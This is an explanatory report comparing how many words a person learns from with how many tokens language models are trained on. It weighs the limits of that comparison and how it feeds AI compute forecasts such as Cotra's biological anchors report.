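# Comparing how much data humans and language models learn from as a basis for AI forecasts

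## Counting the words a person learns from and the tokens a model is trained on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from far more words than any person hears or reads. By adulthood, a person has taken in perhaps a few hundred million words, while developers train their leading models on tens of trillions. AI forecasters have used this comparison in two ways. They have estimated how much computation advanced AI will require from how much a brain performs in its first two decades, since that is evidently enough for general competence. They have also used the gap to judge whether a shortage of data will hold AI back. Models that need so much text could exhaust the supply, but people prove that it is possible to learn from much less.

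Language models process text in *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. One token is on average about 0.8 of an English word. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text by adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. The unit of training computation is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation. Pretraining takes roughly six FLOP per token for each parameter in use, so token counts matter for forecasting computation as well as data.

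*Sample efficiency* means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. The *sample efficiency gap* is the ratio between the data a language model is trained on and the data a person learns from. The gap is so large that people often give it in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. An *anchor* is a known quantity that a forecaster starts from and adjusts to estimate an unknown one. The human word count can serve as an anchor, though it is known only roughly.

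### Words per hour, waking hours, years

Nobody has recorded everything one person heard and read from birth to adulthood, so every figure comes from multiplication. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, supposes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour and arrives at about 200 million by adulthood. Patel does not spell out the hours and years, but 16 waking hours a day for 18 years will do it:

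2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

A rate of 2,000 words an hour is within the range of published averages for adult speech around young children in English-speaking homes, which run from 972 to 2,729, though some of the better evidence is lower. In the Denver area, children from 329 families wore a small recorder in a pocket for a whole day, usually once a month, at ages between two months and four years. Software estimated the number of adult words nearby, and the average was about 12,300 in 12 hours, or roughly 1,000 an hour. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) draws on two other studies of children at home and uses 1,537 words an hour for 12 waking hours a day, or 561,000 words a month. Eighteen years at that rate would come to 121 million words, a little over half of Patel's total.

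Much of the difference between those two totals comes from the number of waking hours assumed. Sixteen hours a day is about right for an adult but far too many for a baby. In *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, Dupoux (2016) assumed only nine hours a day when estimating speech to infants, and advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". But Patel's 2,000 words also cover reading, which the home recordings do not.

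Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) describe the most nearly complete record so far in *The Richness of Experience*. They recorded video and audio in family homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over roughly the first 1,000 days of a child's life. In the eight homes they have analysed, automatic transcription of the speech near the child produced between 6 million and 27 million words per child. The counts vary partly because families took part for different lengths of time (495 to 990 days), and they leave out speech outside the home. The highest count is below the 30 to 40 million words that Frank gives as an approximate upper bound by age three.

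These recordings all stop in early childhood, so a total for age 12, 18 or 20 mostly extends a toddler's rate of listening through school and adolescence. In the Denver recordings, the number of adult words did not rise with age after the first few months. This gives the extension some support up to age four, but it is not evidence about teenagers with phones.

### What counts as hearing a word

The Denver software counted adult speech that was loud and clear enough to register, typically within about ten feet of the child. It did not distinguish words addressed to the child from words the child overheard. It left out television, other children and passages where people talked over each other. Other researchers have made different choices. Some of the sources Dupoux used counted only speech directed at the child. Dupoux raised those counts by about 60 percent, assuming that such speech makes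 up 62 to 64 percent of the total.

A looser definition of input can raise the estimate by much more than that. In *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024) analysed long recordings from a community in lowland Bolivia under several definitions. Their estimate was four times as high when they included overlapping speech, background speech and non-word vocal sounds as when they counted only near, clear speech.

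The number of words heard also varies more between children than between estimates. The 88 infants in *The Natural Language Environment of 9-Month-Old Infants in Sweden* heard an average of 15,152 adult words in 12 hours, but one heard 2,720 and another 37,599. A single day can be unusual, so the lasting difference between families is probably smaller, but this variation is still a reason to use bounds instead of an average.

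*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates lower and upper bounds on the number of words a person takes in. Children in homes with little talk hear about 100,000 words a month. Without any reading, that comes to 6 million words by age 5 and, in Frank's rounding, 30 million by age 20 (the exact product is 24 million). At the high end, children hear about a million words a month, or 60 million by age 5 and somewhat over 200 million by age 20. Someone who also reads two or three 100,000-word books a week for much of 10 to 15 years takes in roughly another 10 million words a year. This raises the rough upper bound for a literate 20-year-old to 400 million words, or more for a person who reads constantly. Few people read two books a week, so the 400 million figure applies to unusually keen readers rather than typical young adults.

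Another widely used figure, 100 million words, comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition in which researchers train language models on small datasets. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* relates this number to what a child hears by age 13. *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024) uses age 12 instead and explains how the organisers reached the number. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, a range based on the Denver recordings, so they hear 24 to 84 million in twelve years, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million. (At 12,300 words a day, the average Denver child would hear about 4.5 million a year.) The figure is therefore generous even for a talkative home, but it excludes the years in which people do most of their reading.

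### Tokens in the dataset and tokens seen in training

Developers know exactly what data they trained a model on, which should make it easier to count than the words a person learns from. But many developers no longer publish the amount, and "how much data" can mean more than one thing.

OpenAI assembled a dataset of about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, which it introduced in 2020, but trained the model on only 300 billion. Training went through Wikipedia more than three times and covered less than half of the filtered web pages. Frank's 2023 comparison uses 500 billion, the size of the dataset, but 300 billion is the better figure for how much text the model learned from, including repeats.

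With small datasets the difference runs the other way, and it can be much larger. For the 2026 paper, Frank trained small models on 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, about what a three-year-old has heard. Each model went through the material 20 times. The distinct text came to about 47 million tokens, and the tokens seen in training to some 940 million. A ratio built on distinct text and a ratio built on tokens seen would therefore differ by a factor of 20 for the same model. (The same figures imply nearly two tokens per word in these transcripts, against the usual 1.25, so converting words to tokens can itself shift a ratio by a factor of about 1.6.)

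For large models the two numbers have generally stayed closer together, and both have grown greatly. Frank's 2023 article lists a trillion tokens for Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, and 3.6 trillion for an industry model whose figure had leaked. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion. In 2025 Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3, including text generated by earlier models, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. For the leading models of 2026 there are mostly estimates. Patel's estimate, given without a breakdown, is "10s to 100s of trillions of tokens", a wide range that reflects how little outsiders know.

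Meta's token count for Llama 4 Scout includes images, which the model also processes as tokens, while the human counts above include only words. Counting everything a person sees would raise the human total by orders of magnitude.

Reinforcement learning complicates the count further. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to how well each attempt turned out. Patel notes that a common method has the model produce hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. The model can generate a great deal of text this way. The pretraining figures for GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 leave this text out, and it is unclear whether Patel's range includes it. The nearest human equivalent is probably a person's own talk and practice, which the Denver word counts also omit. Leaving out both seems simplest, as long as readers understand that the comparison covers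 only pretraining.

### From a thousandfold to nearly a millionfold

The table divides the tokens seen in training by human exposure in tokens, converted from words at 0.8 words per token. The last column uses a round number within Patel's range.

| Human exposure | GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | Llama 3.1 (15 trillion) | A 2026 model, if 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million words: little talk, no reading, to age 20 | 8,000 | 400,000 | 2.7 million |
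| 210 million words: Patel's rate, to age 18 | 1,100 | 57,000 | 380,000 |
| 400 million words: heavy reader, to age 20 | 600 | 30,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 billion words: a whole lifetime | 240 | 12,000 | 80,000 |

The choice of model changes the ratio of tokens to words most. Going from GPT-3 to a model trained on 100 trillion tokens multiplies the ratio by more than 300, while going from the least exposed person to a full lifetime of words divides it by 33. Among recent models, the choice of human figure matters more, because 15 trillion and 100 trillion tokens differ by less than a factor of seven. A forecaster who cares only about current systems therefore gains more from estimating the human number precisely, or at least from deciding which person it should describe.

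The lifetime row is there because of a remark made in a May 2026 conversation among leaders of Google's Gemini project. One of them said humans learn a thousand times as efficiently as current language models, reasoning that a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime and a model learns from trillions. People have credited the remark to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* assigns it to Noam Shazeer, another of the project's leaders, but the transcript is inconsistent about speakers elsewhere, so its attribution is uncertain.

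The remark's human count, a billion words, is about the largest anyone proposes. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, a person would need some 85 years to reach it, and would encounter most of those words long after becoming a competent adult. Even with that count, the gap between a person and a model trained on 15 trillion tokens is 12,000-fold. A thousandfold gap fits a model trained on one or two trillion tokens, roughly the scale of 2022. For the models Google was building in 2026, it is either very loose or too low.

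Patel's "close to a million fold", by contrast, corresponds to the top of Patel's own range. If a word counts as one token, as Patel's arithmetic assumes, the gap between 200 million words and 10 trillion tokens is about 50,000-fold. It reaches a million-fold only at 200 trillion tokens.

Frank's 2023 estimate falls between these two, with a gap of up to five orders of magnitude for children and at least three for the most literate adults. Dividing 3.6 trillion tokens by 30 million words reproduces the upper figure (120,000), and dividing 500 billion by 400 million reproduces the lower one (1,250). Those token counts are for models from 2020 to 2023. Comparing the same people with Llama 3.1 gives ratios of 30,000 to 400,000.

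Some published ratios are mistakes. The Transmitter describes a training set of more than a trillion words as 1,000 times what the average 13-year-old has experienced, which would require the child to have heard a billion words. The ratio is 10,000 if the child has heard 100 million words, which is BabyLM's figure. The same article calculates that a baby would have to hear 200 million words a day until age 13 to match a language model, which does add up to about a trillion.

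## Checking whether the two counts can be compared

Dividing a model's training tokens by the words a person has taken in is a fair comparison only if the person starts from nothing, learns only from language and ends up with the same abilities as the model. None of these conditions quite holds, and on some ways of counting, correcting for them makes the person's total larger than the model's.

### Sight, hearing and touch

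Children learn from what they see as well as what they hear, and the eyes take in a great deal. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put numbers on this in a 2024 lecture at Harvard. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1.15 petabytes

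A dataset of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes. By this count the four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data as the language model, which makes the model the more efficient learner.

Some of these inputs overstate how much data the child receives. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated from them that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second along a million fibres. That is 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second might add 20 percent more information instead of doubling it. Training datasets have also grown. Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens, some of which are images, would fill 80 terabytes. The table extends both versions to age 12.

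| | LeCun's inputs | Corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per second per fibre | 80 | 10 |
| Multiplier for having two eyes | 2 | 1.2 |
| Waking seconds to age 12 | 173 million | 200 million |
| Visual data | 3,500 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Model's training data | 20 terabytes | 80 terabytes |
| Visual data ÷ training data | about 170 | about 4 |

The last figure rises to 15 if we measure the text by its information content instead of its storage size. At roughly one bit per character and four characters per token, 40 trillion tokens contain about 20 terabytes of information. Koch and colleagues also estimated information, so 15 is probably the fairer figure.

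*On the efficiency of human intelligence* calculates how little sensory data a person would need to match a language model. Meta trained Llama 65B on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 22.4 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A three-year-old who is awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 47 million seconds, and would have to take in 474,000 bits a second to match that total. The retinal estimate is more than 20 times that rate.

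The usual reply is that most of these bits repeat what the child has already seen. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by Gwern, calls the raw bitrate meaningless for this reason and puts the useful content of an image at a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, or roughly 25 to a few hundred per waking second. The retinal estimate, at 4 bits per token, comes to 3 million per second. With Patel's total, the ratio for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens falls from 380,000 to between a few hundred and 10,000. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* answers that text is redundant too, since people write about the same few subjects day after day. It is, but few documents are as repetitive as what a child sees when looking at the same room for hours.

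People who cannot see or hear provide better evidence than any count of bits. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, estimates that more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that require the missing sense. Patel makes the same argument. Gwern writes more cautiously that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, note that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although research has linked seeing what words refer to with learning them faster.

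So general intelligence does not depend on most of the visual data, and a ratio that includes all of it is misleading. But data other than language may also matter, since a blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears more than words. Counting bits does not help much here either. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* puts touch at 4 million bits a second, which would give a blind 12-year-old 100 terabytes from the skin alone.

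A related view is that children learn from better data, whatever its quantity. Frank points out that much of what children hear comes from conversations they take part in, often in simplified language. *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025) reports a theory by Caroline Rowland and colleagues that children learn quickly because they create their own chances to learn by exploring, pointing and handling things. In principle, choosing what to learn next could account for the whole gap. But Gwern doubts that children choose well, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times and tend to explore a new game almost at random.

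### Evolution and prior knowledge

A language model starts with random parameters, whereas a baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Infants may be born with basic expectations about objects, agents and events, or with brain wiring that soon produces them. Frank considers this one of the main possible explanations for why humans learn from less data.

The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can have passed on directly. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the genome holds 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 5 terabytes, nearly 7,000 times as much as the genome, so genes cannot contain anything like a trained model's parameters. Patel gives the genome as 3 gigabytes,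 which allows a whole byte per base pair, but the conclusion is the same.

A rough check is to count the whole genome as if it were text. At 4 bits per token, it would add 1.5 billion tokens to the 260 million or so that an adult has taken in at Patel's rate. The ratio for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens would fall from 380,000 to about 57,000. This probably understates the contribution of genes, because a good design can improve learning far more than the same number of bits of text. The code that defines a language model is also tiny, and it determines whether the model learns anything from trillions of tokens.

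Patel therefore suggests that evolution found the brain's learning settings and its loss functions, the measures of error or reward that learning tries to improve. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has argued that the loss functions were the more important discovery. Some evidence from video games supports this. DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark, partly because its designers rewarded it for novelty, which helped in games where points are rare. But it needed billions of frames of play, so the result is better evidence that suitable rewards make learning possible than that they make it fast.

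Adults also use what they have learned since birth. Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much this matters by altering the appearance of a simple platform game. They turned recognisable objects into plain blocks, filled the background with textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made similar things look different, and rotated the game so that gravity pulled sideways. Each change slowed players down. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects all at once, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and they explored almost at random. Most of the changes had little effect on a learning program that the researchers tested on a smaller version of the game, because it started with no knowledge of objects such as ladders and spikes.

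The experiment does not separate inherited knowledge from learned knowledge. It also leaves people with much of both, including how to control a character on a screen and the idea that objects persist. The slowdown of more than tenfold is therefore a lower limit on how much prior knowledge helps in that game, and there is no obvious way to apply it to language.

EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, shows how well a program can do without such knowledge. It learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games, but it did very badly on some that require long exploration. On Private Eye, for example, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people.

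Driving is the usual example on the other side. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, but only after some 16 years of seeing how objects and people move. Patel replies that even if all 16 years count, the total is three to four orders of magnitude less than the data Waymo and Tesla have needed. As a rough check, Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system, or 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is 93,000 hours, about 3,600 times less. Tesla may not have trained on every mile, so the real ratio could be smaller. Byrnes adds that no known algorithm could explore virtual worlds and watch videos for the equivalent of 18 years and then learn to drive in 30 hours of lessons. If he is right, prior experience explains part of the gap, but developers do not yet know how to make a machine benefit from it as much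 as a person does.

### Learning a new task after training

The fairest comparison for an adult may be a model that has finished training. A leading model can often use a made-up notation correctly after seeing one example, and it can work with an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The model adapts to its prompt while its parameters stay the same. Gwern cites it as one of several like-for-like comparisons in which neural networks seem to learn from little data about as well as people do.

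Patel disagrees, citing what AI companies pay for. For each professional skill they want a model to learn, hundreds of specialists write worked examples, marking criteria and explanations of their reasoning. The industry that supplies this material earns billions of dollars a year. The model then practises each task far more often than a student, who might do a textbook problem once or twice. An educated person does not need 100 professors to learn another programming language. Patel also uses this evidence against the argument from evolution, because pretraining should already have made up for whatever the model lacked at the start.

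The two sides are partly describing different things. What a model learns from its prompt is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone supplies it again. Expert data changes the model's parameters and is meant to make it reliable across thousands of variations of a task. Patel's evidence also shows how much data companies find worth buying, which may be more than the model needs. Taken at face value, though, a ratio of a hundred professors to one is far smaller than the ratios for pretraining.

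### Different abilities at the end

People and models do not end up with the same abilities, which makes it hard to compare their sample efficiency. Gwern notes that even a mediocre language model from 2024 could recall far more facts than any one person, and that large models can memorise whole pages after a single pass. People forget most of what they read, but they generalise more robustly and are less prone to baffling errors on simple problems. Gwern's examples come mostly from models up to GPT-4o, and newer models make fewer such errors.

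A model therefore uses some of its trillions of tokens to learn things that no single person knows. A model that needed to know only as much as one adult could presumably learn from less data, though nobody has established how much less. A model can even come out ahead of people, depending on the test. Gwern argues that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to be better than people at predicting the next token.

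The tests are also unequal. Researchers often give models complex reasoning problems, while children get simple tasks and plenty of help. Frank expects a gap to remain even when the tests match, because adults pass most of the tests given to models, though they have encountered only a small fraction as much language.

### Models trained on a child's worth of words

The BabyLM Challenge tests the comparison directly by limiting models to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers provide a corpus of transcribed conversation, children's books, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but since 2024 entrants have been allowed to use their own instead. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 30 submissions to the first round, held in 2023.

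The models do best on grammar. A test called BLiMP shows a model pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and measures how often it assigns the correct one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. GPT-BERT, which won both text tracks in 2024, scored 81.2 percent after training on 10 million words and 86.1 percent after 100 million. Hu and colleagues put the higher score within 2.5 points of the human score. GPT-BERT learns both by predicting the next word, as chatbots do, and by filling in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the following year's round did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens.

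For judging grammar, then, the gap nearly disappears, but there are reasons for caution. The human score is the average for 20 individuals, whose majority verdict is right 96 percent of the time. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model, so GPT-BERT benefited indirectly from far more than 100 million words. The 2024 rules also allowed models to repeat their training text without limit, and one entry went through its corpus 72 times. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) object that a child hears each sentence only once. The organisers have since limited models to about ten passes.

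Progress since 2024 has been slow. In 2025 the winning entry for language tasks in the 100-million-word track scored 58.4 on the combined tests, while versions of GPT-BERT that the organisers had retrained as a baseline reached 63.0. For the 10-million-word track, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten of the top entries on the public leaderboard in September 2026. They scored 67 to 73 percent on grammar. On tracking objects as they move between boxes, they scored 17 to 29 percent, where guessing among five answers would give 20. On everyday physical common sense they scored 36 to 41 percent, where guessing would give 37.5.

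Training on more words has done little to improve models' world knowledge. On EWoK, a test of this knowledge where guessing gives 50 percent, the best score in 2024 was 58.4 percent. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest score on the 2026 leaderboard for 100 million words, 59.5 percent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the training text may not contain the facts being tested. If so, the result is better evidence of what children learn outside language than of how efficiently models use language.

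Language models also struggle with some parts of grammar. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front rather than the first. Children learn to do this, but models trained on up to 50 million words do hardly better than chance on tests of forming questions. Bazin and colleagues find that increasing the training data from 10 million to 100 million words raises grammar scores less than might be expected, and brings no significant improvement in the areas where a model was already weak.

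Attempts to make training more childlike have mostly not helped. Ordering text from simple to difficult rarely raises scores, although The Transmitter describes one exception, in which a model practised predicting hidden nouns and verbs before other kinds of words. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children do no better on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the organisers closed their separate tracks for learning from images and from a teacher model partly because of poor results. No image-trained entry had beaten the organisers' baselines, and no entry that learned from a teacher had beaten the text-trained entries in the main track. However, captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's surroundings, so the image results are only weak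 evidence against the importance of the senses.

The clearest remaining difference is in-context learning. The organisers tried replacing some of their tests with ones that models could answer from examples in the prompt, but models of this size could not do this reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the internal circuits needed for this ability appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 10 to 20 times what an adult has taken in at Patel's rate, yet children can already pick up the rules of a new game.

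## Using a human lifetime to forecast the computation AI will need

The most influential attempt to forecast how much computation AI will need from how much the brain uses is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The report estimates how many FLOP it would take to train *transformative AI* (TAI) with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that much computation. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy would rival that of the Industrial Revolution.

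Cotra weighed six hypotheses, each with its own biological starting point. Three assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain but differ in horizon length, roughly how long a model must act before its developers can tell whether a change has improved it.

| Hypothesis | Starting point | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁷, later raised to 10²⁸ | 5% |
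| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's speed, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome anchor | Brain's speed, one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's speed, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's speed, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

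The remaining 10 percent covers the chance that all six figures are too low. Combined with forecasts of prices, spending and better methods, these weights gave a median date of about 2050. A widely read summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.

### From a brain's speed to a training budget

The lifetime anchor is the hypothesis that training transformative AI takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, adjusted by some factor. Cotra starts with one multiplication:

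10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A billion seconds is about 32 years, the time Cotra allows for a person to reach peak productivity. Stopping at 18 would lower the total by less than half, so the choice of age makes little difference. The brain's speed is much less certain. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. On a log scale, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is near the top of the resulting range if each signal counts as one FLOP, and near the middle if each counts as ten.

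This calculation doesn't use the number of words a person learns from, so it gives the same 10²⁴ FLOP for someone who has heard 30 million words as for someone who has read 400 million. The difference in data between humans and models matters only in the next step, where Cotra raises the estimate by about three orders of magnitude, to 10²⁷ FLOP. One of the four reasons for the increase is that existing models already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Cotra in effect calls the size of the increase "somewhat arbitrary", and gives it a spread of about five orders of magnitude, with a longer tail on the high side.

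### Lifetimes of reading and lifetimes of computation

To compare GPT-3 with a person, Cotra converts its 300 billion training tokens into reading time. At about three tokens a second, they would take 100 billion seconds to read, or 100 lifetimes of 32 years each. This assumes a person reads without stopping, even to sleep, and so gets through 3 billion tokens in 32 years, more than ten times what a real person has taken in by adulthood. A real person might have encountered 200 million words, which makes GPT-3's training data 1,500 times as large if each token counts as one word, or 1,200 times as large at 0.8 words per token.

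The two counts differ by more than a factor of ten, and forecasts based on them could differ by as much. If the data gap alone had set the adjustment, a gap of 100 lifetimes would have put the median at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a gap of 1,500 would have put it at 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Neither figure is a ratio of computation, however. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so at six FLOP per parameter per token its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what a brain performs in 32 years by Cotra's estimate. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 36 times the brain's 32-year total. Yet it trained on about 57,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in by age 18 at Patel's rate. The ratio of computation is much smaller because a language model performs far less computation per token than a brain does between one word and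 the next. The two ratios would be equal only if the model did as much computation per token as a brain does, and no known model comes close.

### Why the anchor received so little weight

Cotra's evidence on data came from GPT-3 and two game-playing systems. OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 200 lifetimes, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, for 10,000. A later tally of 13,300 years of self-play would put AlphaStar's total at only about 400 lifetimes. Cotra expected no major fall in the need for data on the way to transformative AI. That forecast has held up well for language models, though their training sets grew partly because text was cheap and developers had little reason to find out how much less they could use.

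Cotra also compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. Manufacturing an artificial version tends to cost three to five orders of magnitude more than growing the natural one, and training a model is rather like manufacturing a brain. In a comment that the blogger Scott Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph objects to adjustments of this kind. He argues that comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, or solar panels with leaves, reveals little about the learning algorithms of 2020, and would have produced much the same number 20 years earlier or later.

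This is a serious problem because the forecast reduces the requirement for each year of progress after 2020. If the starting figure has no date, there is no reason to start the reductions in that year, and at a threefold improvement a year, moving the start by 20 years changes the result by more than nine orders of magnitude. The objection does not apply to the evidence from GPT-3 and the game-playing systems, which reflects the technology of its time. But Cotra never says how much of the increase depends on that evidence and how much on the other two reasons, which were that a larger model also needs more data, compounding any error in the estimate of its size, and that babies may have inborn knowledge.

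Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a low weight mainly because of a different argument about markets. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If the lifetime anchor were right, there would have been a substantial chance of training transformative AI for that price, and a large chance for between $30 million and $1 billion. Many companies could afford this, but none had done it. Cotra therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and discounted values up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30 percent of the anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸. In hindsight, the fact that no company had done it looks like weak evidence against the anchor. Companies have since spent far more than $1 billion on AI, so their caution in 2020 mostly reflected what they believed at the time.

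Cotra described one way the anchor could prove correct. Developers would need a model much smaller than the brain, running on perhaps 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP for each second of human-speed work, and a task that gives feedback within seconds. Both conditions seemed unlikely in 2020, but they come close to describing today's language models, which get feedback on every token. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training costs, guesses in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time. At two FLOP per parameter and three tokens a second, that is roughly 3 × 10¹² FLOP a second. These models are not yet transformative in Cotra's sense, but they are capable enough that a 5 percent probability for the anchor looks low.

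### If machines learned as brains do

Byrnes argued in 2021 that the lifetime anchor would be the right one if AI came to use the brain's own learning algorithm. In his scenario, human intelligence depends on an algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks, which nobody understands yet but researchers eventually work out. A machine running it should need about as much data as a person, so the amount of text used to train GPT-3 would be irrelevant. The market argument would also fail, since no company can use an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

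Byrnes also thinks that the comparison with manufactured goods counts the same handicap twice. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second already translates the brain's activity into computer operations. Ordinary chips would need about 200 kilowatts to perform that many, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. Adding a penalty of three orders of magnitude for the general inferiority of human inventions would unjustifiably raise the power to 200 megawatts.

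Byrnes would even adjust the anchor downwards. Some circuits of around 30 neurons only send a wave of activity round in a loop, and a programmer could replace a simulation of one with a single line of code that computes a sine wave. If much of the brain can be simplified like this, training would take less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Byrnes thought it plausible (meaning a probability above about 25 percent) that training from scratch would cost less than $10 million.

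By 2025 Byrnes had lowered his guess further, to one consumer gaming GPU (a home computer's graphics chip), which he thought would be enough to train a human-level AI and run it at human speed. Such a chip performs perhaps 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so it would need about 300 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in one year, the algorithm could use only about a three-hundredth of Cotra's figure for the brain. Byrnes says he bases his low estimates mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, and only partly on how little data it needs.

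A 2026 reply to Byrnes argues that learning from less data usually takes more computation. In one recent method, a model learns to write new documents related to those it already has, and developers add these to its training text. This achieved up to 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought, but it required extra computation to match up documents, train the writer and generate the text. Game-playing systems that practise in their own model of a game also use more computation to learn from less data. There are exceptions, such as starting a language model on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns, which made its later training on real text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

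Byrnes replies that practice inside a system's own model still counts as practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program, played 40 million games against itself, and he would count them all even if it could have learned the rules from 100. He argues that people cannot have practiced in their heads on that scale, because someone replaying a memory takes in little else at the time. If the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for the brain is about right, the brain is then an exception to the rule that learning from less data takes more computation. But that rule describes existing methods, and Byrnes's estimate depends on one that researchers have not found. The progress since 2021 has come from neural networks.

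### The rate at which methods improved

Better methods let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. Forecasters multiply this gain by the growth in physical computation to get the growth in *effective computation*. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that effective computation has grown 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra's report and a 2023 model based on it had assumed 3.6-fold. (The review also gives 3.6-fold as the actual growth in physical computation alone, so one of these two figures may be a slip.)

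Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30 percent a year. The true rate was closer to 200 percent, or a threefold improvement each year. Cotra had admitted to doing very little research on this part. The estimate was based mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers cannot directly optimise for a transformative task that no model can yet perform. Alexander argues that Cotra should have assumed faster progress than in the study, because methods improve faster on hard problems at the frontier than on an easy one like AlexNet's.

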